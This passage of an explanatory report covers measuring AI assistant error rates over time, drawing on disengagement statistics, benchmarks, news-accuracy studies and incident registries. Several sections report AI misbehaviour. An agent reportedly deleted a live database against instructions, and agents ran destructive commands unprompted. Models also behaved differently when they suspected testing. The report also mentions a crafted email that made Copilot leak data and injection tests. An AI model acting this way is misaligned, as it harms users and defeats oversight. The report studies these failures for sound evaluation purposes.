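Draft replies are the hardest case. If one reply in 1,000 leaked bank details, that would add a full point of risk per output, but the sample would probably miss it. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score for a related reason. An agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1% can still have a good average. They treat safety as a separate requirement. The team does the same with level 4 errors by listing each one, including any from user reports, whatever the average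 risk for that task.

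## Telling whether reliability has changed over time

The invented team's 6% error rate for summaries describes one quarter's outputs from one version of its assistant. A manager who reads that figure a year later needs to know whether it still applies. The team also wants to know whether its repairs have worked.

### What makes an old rate expire

Pan and colleagues want organisations to document every change to a model, prompt, tool or workflow and retest the parts it affects. The team's figures could go out of date for any of these reasons:

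- The supplier replaces the model.
- A colleague rewrites the standing instructions for summaries.
- The assistant gets a new search tool, which returns different studies.
- Someone revises the policy pages that the assistant uses for draft replies.
- The legal department starts using the assistant and asks for summaries of longer contracts.

The measured rate can also rise because reviewers catch more of the errors. If training raised their detection rate from 75% to 90%, they would find errors in 7.2% of summaries instead of 6%, even if the assistant had not changed. The team therefore repeats the test with planted errors every quarter. It also mixes some old outputs, with the dates removed, into each new sample to see whether reviewers still judge them the same way.

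Every entry in the error log and every output in the event log needs to record the model version, because calculating a version's error rate requires counts of both its errors and its outputs. In a well-known example of a model getting worse, the share of GPT-4's programs that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10% between March and June 2023. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, describe this as happening without a version change, but Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, point out that the original researchers had compared two explicitly different versions.

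A model can also change while its name stays the same. Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 online services that supply AI models, checking each one hourly for up to several months. They sent the letter "x" and recorded the probabilities the model gave to possible first words of its answer. These probabilities vary slightly even when nobody has changed anything, so the researchers looked for large, sudden shifts. They found 37 suspected changes across 29 services, and none in the 19 OpenAI services they monitored. No provider confirmed a particular change, although one said it made changes regularly.

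A shift in these probabilities does not show whether the answers became better or worse. To find that out, someone has to test the model on real tasks.

### Rerunning a fixed set of test cases

The team keeps 200 past requests with agreed correct results, 50 for each task type. It runs them after every known change and once a month in between. In an example from *AI Assurance* (2026), a travel assistant that used to follow an instruction to recommend non-stop flights first occasionally ignores that instruction after an unannounced update. The monthly runs might catch this, but software that monitors only crashes and delays would not.

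A fixed set of cases makes small changes easier to detect. Suppose the old version failed 12 of the 200 cases and the new one fails 6. If these were separate random samples, chance would produce a difference at least that large about 15% of the time. But both versions handled the same cases, so the team can check which results changed. If six cases went from fail to pass and none went the other way, the probability that all six would change in the same direction by chance is 2 × 0.5⁶, or about 3%.

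The total number of failures can fall even when an update causes new ones. If the update had repaired ten cases and broken four others, the total would still have fallen from 12 to 6. Chishti and colleagues recommend setting a separate pass mark for each category of risk, so that a gain in one cannot hide a loss in another. They tried this on seven Claude models with 25 programming requests. Results were stable for database and login code but varied more between models for tasks that required a strict data format. The trial was small, and they chose their pass marks by intuition.

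The team should run each case several times, because a single failure is weak evidence that reliability has changed. In the same trial, a database function from one model passed every test one day and failed one the next. Chishti and colleagues suspected an unannounced change, but they also saw identical requests pass in one run and fail in another.

Test sets made from logged errors can show improvement when there is none. If the team collects 50 requests that went wrong once, and the assistant fails each of them 60% of the time, rerunning them on the unchanged assistant will produce about 20 correct answers. The team avoids this by rerunning the whole set on the old version and comparing the result with the new version's. The monthly runs also ensure that the team has a recent result for the old version if the supplier withdraws it without notice.

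The team also changes one thing at a time, testing the new model first with the old prompt and then with the new prompt. *AI Assurance* ranks changing the model and prompt together as the riskiest kind of update, because a tester cannot tell which change caused a new fault.

A good result on the fixed set applies only to those 200 cases. People may adjust the prompts until those requests succeed, and the set will gradually stop resembling current work. The team still needs random samples to learn whether the error rate in real use has changed.

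### Testing for a trend in California's self-driving cars

Pan and colleagues also tested whether the disengagement rates of California's self-driving cars changed between December 2017 and November 2019. Their data cover 479 disengagements by four companies. For each company, they modelled the number expected in month *t* as:

expected disengagements = miles driven × exp(α + β*t*)

Here α sets the starting rate and β sets the trend. The rate per mile changes by a factor of exp(β) each month, so a β of −0.072 means it falls by about 7% a month.

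The first step was to assume that the monthly counts follow a Poisson distribution, which describes events that happen independently. The variance of a Poisson count equals its average, so a month with nine expected disengagements would have a standard deviation of three.

Real counts often vary more than this, which statisticians call overdispersion. Pan and colleagues measured it for each company:

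φ = sum of [(observed − expected)² / expected] / (number of months − 2)

The 2 accounts for the two fitted values, α and β. If the Poisson assumption holds, φ should be close to 1. If φ is larger, the trend is less certain than it appears, and multiplying the trend's standard error by √φ corrects for this. The table combines their results with the mileage from an earlier analysis of the same reports, *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data* (Hong, Min and colleagues, 2021). The intervals in the table use the corrected standard errors.

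| Company | Disengagements | Thousand miles | Rate per thousand miles | φ | Change in rate per month | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 2,710 | 0.083 | 2.03 | −2.1% | −5.1% to +1.0% |
| Cruise | 154 | 1,279 | 0.120 | 1.09 | −7.0% | −9.1% to −4.7% |
| Pony AI | 43 | 191 | 0.225 | 2.99 | −13.6% | −20.4% to −6.2% |
| Zoox | 58 | 98 | 0.593 | 1.12 | +0.8% | −3.6% to +5.5% |

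Cruise and Pony AI had falling rates even after the correction. Zoox's rate was roughly flat, but its cars had driven too few miles to rule out a moderate change in either direction.

Waymo is the hardest case to judge. Its estimated rate fell by 2.1% a month, or about 38% between the first month and the last, but this estimate is uncertain. Waymo's monthly counts had about twice the variance that the Poisson model predicts, and correcting for this raises the standard error of β from 0.011 to 0.016. The confidence interval then runs from a 70% fall over the period to a 27% rise. If Waymo's rate had not changed at all, chance would produce a trend at least this steep, up or down, about one time in five. Pan and colleagues conclude that it is more honest to keep monitoring than to report progress.

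Hong and colleagues concluded that Waymo had improved from about 0.1 to 0.05 disengagements per thousand miles. They used the exact dates and the records of individual cars, which the monthly totals leave out, but their trend curve assumed Poisson variation. A more flexible curve fitted Waymo's data considerably better, which suggests that the rate rose and fell along the way. Waymo may well have improved, but we can't be sure from these data.

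Pony AI's trend is also hard to interpret, although its interval excludes zero. Hong and colleagues found that all its disengagements in roughly the first 200 days came from two cars that drove very little. The high starting rate may therefore reflect how the company used those two cars as much as the state of its software. The √φ correction allows for extra variation but does not show what caused it. Pan and colleagues mention changes in the fleet and the mix of routes as possible causes.

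### What a disengagement does not capture

A disengagement often depends on a person's decision and need not involve a crash. If a car does something dangerous and the driver does not intervene, no disengagement occurs. A cautious driver may also take over when the car would have driven safely. The disengagement rate could therefore fall because the software improved or because drivers became less cautious.

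The California regulation *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* used to require reports of deactivations that followed a detected failure or were needed for safe operation. But the reports also included precautionary and routine interventions, according to the *Final Statement of Reasons* for the new rules from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles. The department dropped the reports because they "did not provide meaningful safety insights".

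California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026) states that disengagement reports are not designed for comparing companies and do not cover cars operating under deployment permits. Comparing a company with itself over time avoids some of these problems, but only if its drivers and routes stay much the same.

California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced the replacement in April. Companies must now report system failures, immobilised vehicles, hard braking and miles travelled. Instruments can measure hard braking, so recording it depends less on a driver's judgement. The department's proposal set the threshold at a deceleration above 5 metres per second squared that lasts at least half a second and slows the vehicle by at least 3 metres per second, on roads with a speed limit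 of 35 miles per hour or more.

An office can make a similar choice by counting the invoice totals that differ from the original rather than the replies that users rewrite, because rewrites depend on users' taste and patience.

### The same calculation in an office

The hypothetical team can measure exposure in outputs instead of miles. If the errors come from a review sample, the exposure is the number of outputs that reviewers checked, not the total number the assistant produced.

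Suppose the team checks 100 summaries a month for a year, and the supplier updates the model halfway through.

| Period | Errors in each month | Total | Errors per 100 summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six months before the update | 3, 12, 5, 11, 4, 7 | 42 | 7 |
| Six months after the update | 2, 8, 1, 5, 6, 2 | 24 | 4 |

The rate after the update is 24/42, or 0.57, times the rate before it. Under the Poisson assumption, the standard error of the logarithm of this ratio is √(1/42 + 1/24), or 0.256. The 95% interval for the ratio is 0.35 to 0.94, which excludes 1, so the improvement looks real.

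But the monthly counts vary too much for that assumption. The squared differences from the expected 7 or 4 errors, each divided by the expected number, add up to 19.5. Dividing that by 10 (12 months minus two fitted rates) gives a φ of 1.95. Multiplying the standard error by √1.95 widens the interval to 0.28–1.15, which includes 1. The update may have helped, but the team cannot yet rule out chance.

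The bad months may have a common cause, such as a batch of poor scans. If so, the team should compare summaries of clean scans from before and after the update. Other things may also have changed in the same month, so a fall in errors is stronger evidence that the update caused it if results on the fixed test cases improved too.

### How many outputs it takes to detect a change

Before looking for an improvement, the team should work out whether its sample could reveal one. If the error rate falls from *p*₁ to *p*₂, the number of outputs needed in each period is approximately:

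*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 1.96 limits false findings to 5% when nothing has changed. The 0.84 gives the comparison 80% power, so it would detect a real change of this size four times in five. Detecting a fall in the error rate from 6% to 3% requires 7.84 × 0.0855 / 0.0009, or about 750 outputs in each period.

| Change in error rate | Outputs to check in each period |
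|---|---|
| 18% to 9% | about 220 |
| 6% to 12% | about 350 |
| 6% to 3% | about 750 |
| 3% to 1.5% | about 1,530 |

Checking 750 summaries at six minutes each takes 75 hours. If the team checks only its usual sample of 100 in each quarter, it has less than a one in five chance of detecting that the error rate has halved, so a result of "no significant change" would be almost no evidence that the rate had stayed the same. If the errors are overdispersed with a φ of 2, the team would need to check about twice as many outputs.

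The team could combine several quarters, if the version stayed the same, or focus on source searches, where errors are common enough for a smaller sample to be useful. It should not test for a difference every month and stop at the first significant result, because that would raise the risk of a false finding above 5%.

### Earlier warning with control charts

Methods designed for repeated checking account for that risk. A control chart plots the errors found in each period and raises an alarm when the count exceeds a preset limit. If the team checks 100 summaries a month and the usual error rate is 6%, the standard deviation is √(100 × 0.06 × 0.94), or about 2.4 errors. The conventional upper limit is three standard deviations above the average, or 13.1, so 14 errors in a month would trigger an alarm.

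This catches sudden deterioration but can miss a smaller rise. A cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, adds up the excess over several months:

new score = previous score + errors this month − 9, or 0 if the result is negative

Nine is halfway between the usual 6 errors and the 12 that the team most wants to detect. The team raises an alarm when the score reaches 5. If four successive months have 10, 11, 10 and 12 errors, none of them would trigger an alarm on the control chart, but the scores are 1, 3, 4 and 7, so the team raises an alarm in the fourth month.

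| Method | Average time between false alarms at 6% | Average time to alarm if the rate rises to 9% | Average time to alarm if the rate rises to 12% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control chart | 383 months | 16 months | 3.2 months |
| CUSUM | 249 months | 8 months | 2.3 months |

The CUSUM detects the smaller rise in half the time but raises more false alarms. Pan and colleagues recommend choosing a method based on the consequences of false alarms and late detection. A team whose errors could lead to wrong payments might accept several false alarms a year to learn of a problem sooner.

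The figures in the table assume that errors are independent and that the usual rate is 6%. If the monthly variance were twice the Poisson figure, the control chart could give a false alarm about every 31 months instead of every 383. If the usual rate were 8%, which the original sample of 100 summaries does not rule out, it would give one about every three years. The team should therefore set the chart's limits from many months of data, using the variation it has observed.

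Monitoring more things also produces more false alarms. Chauvin and colleagues had about 43 years of hourly observations in total across the services they monitored. A rule with one false alarm in 383 checks would have produced nearly a thousand false alarms. They reported a change only when the shift was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average and large in absolute terms. Such a strict rule avoids most false alarms but will miss small changes.

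When an alarm sounds, the team first looks for a new version, a new group of users or a change of reviewer. It then reruns the fixed test cases. If those results have not changed, the cause may be a few difficult documents or a single session in which one mistake followed another.

### Whether one error predicts another

Errors within a session may be linked, because an AI agent can treat an earlier mistake as a fact and build on it. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* found that past errors help predict later ones and measured the size of the effect. It used 163 coding sessions in which reviewers had identified two kinds of error: invalid actions and false statements about the project.

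The paper fitted two statistical models to 85 sessions and tested them on the other 78, which contained 52 errors. The simpler model used the project, how long the session had run and, where available, which AI model was in use. The other model also used earlier errors, whose influence faded over a few minutes. A model scored higher when it gave a higher probability to what happened.

Using the error history improved the total score by 15.3 units on a logarithmic scale, with a 90% interval of 6.1 to 25.2. About 10 units came from better predictions of when errors occurred, and the rest came from better predictions of their kind. Averaged over the 52 errors, the timing gain is equivalent to assigning each error a likelihood about 21% higher. This gain is useful for deciding where to look, but far too small to forecast the next error reliably.

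The evidence is also limited. Only eight of the 78 test sessions contained more than one error. An earlier version of the test, with 26 sessions and 20 errors, showed smaller gains, with 95% intervals that included zero. The paper describes its analysis as exploratory and its error labels as provisional.

A second dataset, of 950 runs in which 12 AI models worked through simulated tasks, supports the same conclusion. Failures here are technical ones, such as calling a tool that does not exist. At least one step failed in 159 runs (17%), and 53 of those runs (33%) had another failed step. Differences in how prone models and tasks are to failure could explain much of this clustering. But error history still improved predictions by 4.2 units per 1,000 decisions (90% interval 1.9 to 7.0) after the paper adjusted for the model, the task and the stage of the run.

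Neither dataset shows that the first error caused the next, since a difficult stretch of work could have produced both. Either way, errors cluster, so the invented team records a session number for every output and counts both total errors and sessions with at least one error. If errors rise from 6 to 14 in a month but the number of affected sessions stays at 5, the team examines those sessions before it blames the latest update.

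## What existing records show about errors in different tasks

Measuring a trend takes months of sampling, and a team that has just started its log has no figures. Suppose the invented team wants its assistant to start writing a weekly briefing on news about late payment and sending routine replies to customers without a person's approval. The team has no record of either task, so it looks at what other organisations have measured.

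### Customer service and general assistant tasks

Rabanser and colleagues, at Princeton University, tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on two benchmarks, τ-bench and GAIA. τ-bench simulates airline customer service, where an agent talks to a customer and can change bookings or issue refunds. GAIA consists of general tasks that require browsing the web, working with files and reasoning in several steps. The final version of the study uses 26 tasks from τ-bench and 165 from GAIA.

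Each agent attempted every task five times under the same conditions. The researchers also reworded the requests, changed data formats and made tools fail at random to measure how much accuracy fell.

Their outcome consistency score is (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of attempts that succeeded. With five attempts, a task can score only 1 (all five had the same result), 0.36 (four did) or 0.04 (three did). So few attempts also make agents look more consistent than they are. An agent that succeeded at random half the time should score 0, but over five attempts it would average 0.2.

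Readers should use the final version of the study, because the preprint's formula gave 0 to every task whose five results were not identical. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* explains the correction. It also describes three ways in which agents could have found GAIA's answers, including copies on public websites, which the researchers have since blocked.

Consistency is different from accuracy. One agent in the tracker was right 16.7% of the time but had an outcome consistency of 0.80, because it failed most tasks every time. Another was right 80% of the time and had an outcome consistency of 0.85.

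Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose steadily on both τ-bench and GAIA. Overall reliability, which combines consistency, robustness and how well agents predict their own success, improved moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that τ-bench's more structured tasks may make consistent behaviour easier, but the difficulty of the benchmarks and their testing method may also have contributed.

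When requests were reworded, most leading models largely maintained their accuracy on τ-bench, but several lost considerable accuracy on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest this is because an airline agent has only a few possible actions, which limits the effect of a misreading, whereas an agent on the open web may run an entirely different search.

The agents' own confidence was of limited use in predicting their errors. Newer models' confidence predicts failure somewhat better than older models' did on τ-bench, but not on GAIA. Even on τ-bench, discarding an agent's least confident answers usually raised accuracy no more than discarding answers at random.

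The invented team's automatic replies resemble the airline tasks, since both involve written policies and few possible actions. The airline agents' most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount, so the team still has a person approve any reply that mentions money. The news briefing is closer to GAIA. The team writes one standard request for it, because small differences in wording might change the result.

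These are reasonable precautions, but the team cannot take its error rates from the study. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that the study's two benchmarks cover a narrow range of work and that they tested each with only one set of supporting software. A language model judged the safety violations, and their choice of metrics was partly subjective. Where they could, they turned off the setting that adds randomness to a model's answers, so agents in ordinary use may be less consistent than the study found.

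The customer service test is also small. An agent that succeeded on 21 of the 26 tasks would have a 95% Wilson interval of 62–91% for its success rate. Repeating the same tasks five times does little to narrow that interval.

Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability needs to be measured separately from accuracy, because two equally accurate models can fail in very different ways. They make an exception near perfect accuracy, since a model that was always right would also be perfectly consistent. The newest OpenAI model they tested was GPT-5.5, which the company has since followed with GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. Newer models may do better, so the published scores are not a safe guide for a team using a current one.

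### OpenAI's success rates by type of research work

A record of real work avoids some of the weaknesses of a benchmark. OpenAI estimated how often agents completed its researchers' tasks without human help, and the rate varied greatly by type of work. The table combines figures OpenAI published with figures news outlets took from the same report. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) gives the three broad categories, and *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) gives the figures for technical questions and for building environments. The figures for monitoring and serving code cover 1 August to 18 October, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

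| Type of work | Estimated success without human help |
|---|---|
| **Specific tasks** | |
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code that serves models to users | 25% |
| **Broad categories** | |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Research infrastructure | 43% |

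Agents also completed a smaller share of longer tasks. In October, they completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of tasks that would take four to eight hours, up from 13% in March for the longer group.

A 79% rate of success without help does not imply a 21% error rate, because a task completed perfectly after one useful hint from a researcher would not count as a success. TechRadar also reports that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people considerable effort to correct.

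The researchers chose which tasks to delegate. If they gave agents only the easier coding jobs, the success rate for all such coding would be lower than 25%.

The invented team does no work like this, and the 69% success rate for communication among AI researchers is a poor guide to letters about overdue invoices. The team can still learn how much success varied between tasks within one company. If a supplier offers a single success rate for all office work, the team should ask for the figures by task.

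### AI answers about news

One study is a closer match for the team's planned briefing. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (October 2025), the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC asked journalists to check more than 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity for accuracy, sourcing, context and the separation of opinion from fact. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) shows that people were still using the study as evidence in July 2026.

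According to AIB's *AI assistants misrepresent news content, says major study*, 45% of answers had at least one significant issue, 31% had serious sourcing problems, and 20% had major accuracy errors. The last two figures add up to more than 45%, so at least 6% of answers had both faults.

The 45% average does not describe any of the four assistants well. Gemini had significant issues in 76% of its answers. If each assistant supplied a quarter of the answers, the other three averaged about 35%.

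The results also varied by broadcaster. DW, Germany's international broadcaster, found issues in 53% of answers, compared with 37% at the BBC. Differences in language, questions and the journalists' strictness may all have contributed.

Comparisons over time need the same care. An earlier BBC study found significant issues in 51% of answers. The EBU report warns against comparing that figure directly with the international result of 45%. It instead compares the BBC's two results, which show a fall of 14 percentage points, from 51% to 37%. Using the international result would show a fall of only 6 points.

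*Jak sztuczna inteligencja przeinacza wiadomości. Analiza PBC* (Markowska, 2026) describes a Polish replication with similar results.

Newer tests of news answers had more encouraging results, but they measured different things. For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), the US broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, put 30 questions to chatbots and search engines. Each question was based on a false story that China, Iran or Russia had promoted. Chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. This does not show that the share of faulty news answers has fallen from 45% to 25%, because NPR's questions all concerned false stories, which few ordinary requests do, and an EBU journalist could mark down a correct answer for a missing source.

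*Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the first report from a benchmark by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, examined whether chatbots' answers stayed the same. According to TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu* (2026), researchers asked five chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks from mid-July. The chatbots were usually right, but some gave a correct answer one day and a wrong one the next.

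Several mistakes involved dates. In September, DeepSeek still named Keir Starmer as prime minister, although Andy Burnham had taken over in July. When asked how many migrants had reached Britain in small boats in the first half of the year, Gemini took a running total for 1 August and subtracted July's arrivals but not those on 1 August.

Asking five chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks would produce about 7,700 answers. Because so few questions are covered, the benchmark is much better evidence of day-to-day changes than of how often chatbots get news questions wrong in general.

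The team decides to open every link and check the date of every figure in its own briefing. It doesn't use any of the published percentages as its expected error rate, because the assistants, questions and definitions of error were all different.

### What a "hallucination rate" is a share of

A percentage taken from another source can also mislead because of its denominator. The testing firm Artificial Analysis publishes a "hallucination rate" for its factual test, AA-Omniscience. The firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026) gives a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026) gives 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

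Many readers would assume that GPT-6.2 Astra was wrong on 59% of the questions. In fact, the firm divides wrong answers by the number of questions that the model did not answer correctly:

hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + questions declined)

The rate measures how often a model guesses when it does not know the answer. A reader also needs the model's accuracy to work out how often it is wrong overall. If a model with a 59% rate answered 70% of questions correctly, it would be wrong on 0.59 × 30%, or about 18% of all questions.

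The choice of denominator can change which model looks worst. OpenAI published accuracy and hallucination figures for three older models on PersonQA, a test of facts about people. The table is based on the assumption that both figures are shares of all questions and that the models declined the rest.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Wrong, as a share of answers given | Wrong, as a share of questions not answered correctly |
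|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 59% | 33% | 8% | 36% | 80% |
| o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 16% | 57% | 75% |
| o1 | 47% | 16% | 37% | 25% | 30% |

The o4-mini model gave the most wrong answers, but o3 had the highest error rate by Artificial Analysis's method because it seldom declined a question. The number of wrong answers would be more useful to someone who has to correct them, while the rate would be more useful to someone who wants an assistant that admits when it does not know.

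The invented team's data could produce the same confusion. Its reviewers found faults in 18 of 100 source searches. Suppose the assistant correctly said in another six that it could find no suitable study. The error rate is then 18% of all searches, 19% of the searches that returned references, or 75% by Artificial Analysis's method. The team reports the 18% figure and separately lists the six searches that found no suitable study.

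Leaving out unclear cases changes the denominator too. According to The Rundown AI, the success charts in OpenAI's September report excluded uncertain outcomes. If 40 tasks in 100 succeeded, 10 failed and 50 were unclear, such a chart would show 80% success, while the true figure could be from 40% to 90%.

### What incident collections can show

The team found no published error rate for its automatic replies, so it turns to collections of AI failures. The AI Incident Database groups public reports about the same event into one incident. Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) describe a similar collection for AI agents in *The Agent Incident Registry*. They searched 17 types of source and found 602 candidates. After they merged 115 duplicates, 487 records from 2022 to 2026 remained. Every record must have a source and a quotation that supports it.

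The registry separates actual harm from demonstrations of what could go wrong. In July 2025, an agent from the software company Replit reportedly deleted a live database despite repeated instructions not to make changes, which counts as actual harm. A month earlier, researchers had shown that a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data. The registry lists that case as a demonstration because nobody documented any harm to a customer.

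Of the 336 records in which a generative AI agent acted, 81 (24%) involved actual harm. This share depends heavily on who publishes reports, so it does not measure how often agents cause harm, or even how often their failures do. One security research website supplied 75 of the records, and none of those 75 involved actual harm. Without that site the share rises to 31%, and without the ten largest sources it is 40%.

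The registry can also make some agents look more dangerous than the evidence justifies. Actual harm appears in 54% of the records about fully autonomous agents and 8% of those about assistants. But 76 of the 83 assistant records came from researchers who disclosed or demonstrated a weakness, and harm is rare in such records whatever the type of system. Among attacks and accidental failures in real use, harm occurred in 6 of the 7 records about assistants and 30 of the 33 about fully autonomous agents.

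Nobody knows how many times these agents ran without an incident, so the registry has no count of total runs. Kumar and colleagues also note that people seldom report safeguards that worked. They compare the registry with NASA's voluntary reporting system for aviation safety. NASA warns that reports to that system cannot be used to estimate how often incidents happen or whether they are increasing.

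Damien Charlotin's database of court filings with invented citations has the same limitation. It shows that this error can get past a lawyer and reach a court, but calculating a failure rate would also require knowing how many filings lawyers prepared with AI and how many invented citations someone removed before filing or nobody noticed. The number of cases could rise because lawyers are using AI more, judges are checking more carefully, or the tools have become worse.

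In the first five months of another trial, Full Fact identified 39 major errors in chatbots' answers about claims it was checking. An error rate cannot be calculated without the number of answers it assessed, and even then the rate would apply only to claims that fact-checkers had already picked out as doubtful.

Incident collections are more useful for deciding what to test. The registry has 92 records of failures that no attacker provoked, and 87 of them involved actual harm. In some, agents ran destructive commands or published material without being told to. Kumar and colleagues compared these records with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 security tests. Each test hides an attacker's instruction in material that the agent reads, so none would reveal an agent that does damage without an attacker.

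The team in the invented example therefore adds cases that check for accidental failures to its fixed test set. In one, a user asks for a draft but does not ask the assistant to send it. In another, two customers have the same surname. If the assistant sends the draft or writes to the wrong customer, the team finds a serious fault before any customer does.

The registry's labels warrant some caution because the second person who checked each record could see the first person's decisions, so the check did not measure how often two people would agree independently. The researchers also disclose as a conflict of interest that their employer sells security products for AI agents. The sources for 390 of the 487 records do not mention whether any safeguard worked, so the registry is little help in choosing one.

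### How much weight to give borrowed figures

A published record is most useful when its tasks make the same demands as the team's own. *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* (Prunty, Tešić and colleagues, 2026) compares a benchmark score to a high jumper's success rate. Nobody can predict an athlete's next jump from an 85% success rate without knowing how high the bars were.

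Prunty and colleagues estimate an AI system's level on 18 capabilities, such as types of memory and communication. They also asked 410 employees in six fields which capabilities mattered most in their work. Combining the two gives a score for how well a system suits a task. The score helps an organisation decide which tasks to try first, but it does not show whether the system is good enough, so the researchers still recommend a pilot.

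More simply, the team can list what a task requires. The news briefing needs recent facts, correct dates and accurate attribution. The EBU and Full Fact studies tested these requirements, so their findings are more relevant to the briefing than a higher mathematics benchmark score.

Comparisons between systems may also carry over from tests to real use better than the rates themselves. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study of whether models respected warnings. Models that often reasoned about being tested respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, so the test rates were misleading. Still, the models that did better in the test also tended to do better in real use. The study covers only one type of behaviour, but it suggests that a published test might help the team choose between two assistants, even if their error rates in its office would differ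 from those in the test.

Once the team has some results of its own, it can combine them with a borrowed rate by partial pooling, the method it used for translations. Suppose it checks 40 briefings and finds major accuracy errors in two. The EBU study found such errors in 20% of answers. If the team treats that figure as worth ten of its own outputs, it adds two errors and eight good outputs:

estimated rate = (2 + 2) / (40 + 10) = 8%

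If the team gave full weight to 3,000 EBU answers, it would add 600 errors and 2,400 good answers. Its estimate would become 602 / 3,040, or 19.8%, and its own results would have almost no effect. The large sample makes the EBU's figure a precise measurement of the assistants it tested in 2025, but those were different assistants doing different work, and checking more answers would not change that.

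## Using the log to decide how far to trust the AI

The invented team's reviewers found errors in 18 of 100 source searches and in none of 100 draft replies. The team still has to decide which outputs to check, which to use without checking, and which tasks people should do without the assistant.

### Over-reliance and under-reliance

Trust in an AI can be miscalibrated in two ways. Over-reliance means accepting wrong output, and under-reliance means rejecting correct output or doing by hand a task the AI would have done well.

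Experimenters can measure over-reliance and under-reliance by asking for a person's own answer before showing the AI's. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) defines over-reliance as switching from a right answer to the AI's wrong one, and under-reliance as keeping a wrong answer when the AI has the right one. If the person and the AI agree from the start, experimenters can't judge reliance from the final decision.

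Offices seldom record what users would have answered without the AI, and an error log shows only one of the two ways users can misjudge its outputs. The log includes wrong outputs that users accepted, once someone finds them, but not correct outputs that they rejected, so the team also checks a sample of rejected outputs. If 20 of 50 rejected summaries turn out to have been right, users are discarding some of the AI's useful work.

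Researchers studied how far to trust automation long before chat assistants existed. Recent work, such as *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026), still cites Lee and See's *Trust in Automation: Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (2004) on this question. Appropriate reliance may mean trusting a system less as well as more.

### Why personal experience is a poor guide

Most users see too few outputs to judge an error rate. If 3% of data extractions are faulty, a user who receives 30 extractions has about a 40% chance of getting no faulty ones. About one user in 17 will get three or more, and may conclude that the assistant fails at least 10% of the time.

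Users also miss many errors. In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) analysed 100,000 chatbot conversations and found that users gave no overt sign of a problem in 79% of failures, though some may have noticed and said nothing. When the researchers replaced the 2024-era answers with answers from three newer models, failures became much rarer, but the great majority of those that remained still drew no reaction.

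People can give too much weight to a failure they notice. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey named this "algorithm aversion" in 2015. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) summarises it as a tendency to stop using simple algorithmic tools after seeing even minor mistakes, and to judge the tools more harshly than a human adviser.

People do not always overreact. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) found that people changed their minds too slowly. The 240 participants worked with a simulated assistant that was right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel plans and 90% on questions about pictures. For each of ten cases per task, they chose whether to answer themselves or let the AI answer, and then saw the correct answer.

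After each result, people adjusted their estimate of the AI's accuracy in the right direction, but only about half as far as they should have according to probability theory. Suppose someone believes an assistant is right 80% of the time, as firmly as if they had seen eight successes in ten outputs. One more failure should lower their estimate to 8/11, or 73%. If they adjusted only half as far, they would lower it to about 76%.

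The same experiment showed that people take success at one task as evidence about another. When someone's final estimate of accuracy on one task was 10 points higher, their first estimate for the next task was 3 to 4 points higher. The tasks had unrelated accuracy levels, but people still based their decisions to delegate on these beliefs. With a real assistant, some carry-over can be reasonable because its tasks may share causes of error, which is also the idea behind partial pooling.

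In *Beyond Accuracy* (2019), Bansal and colleagues studied users' mental models, meaning their ideas of what an AI can and cannot do. According to Biswas and colleagues, these ideas, and how people used them to accept or override recommendations, affected how well the person and the AI performed together.

### An experiment on error rates and task difficulty

Anthis and colleagues tested whether people rely less on an AI that makes more errors, and whether errors on easy tasks reduce that reliance more than errors on hard ones. They recruited 577 US adults for an online experiment with a tool that draws diagrams from written requests.

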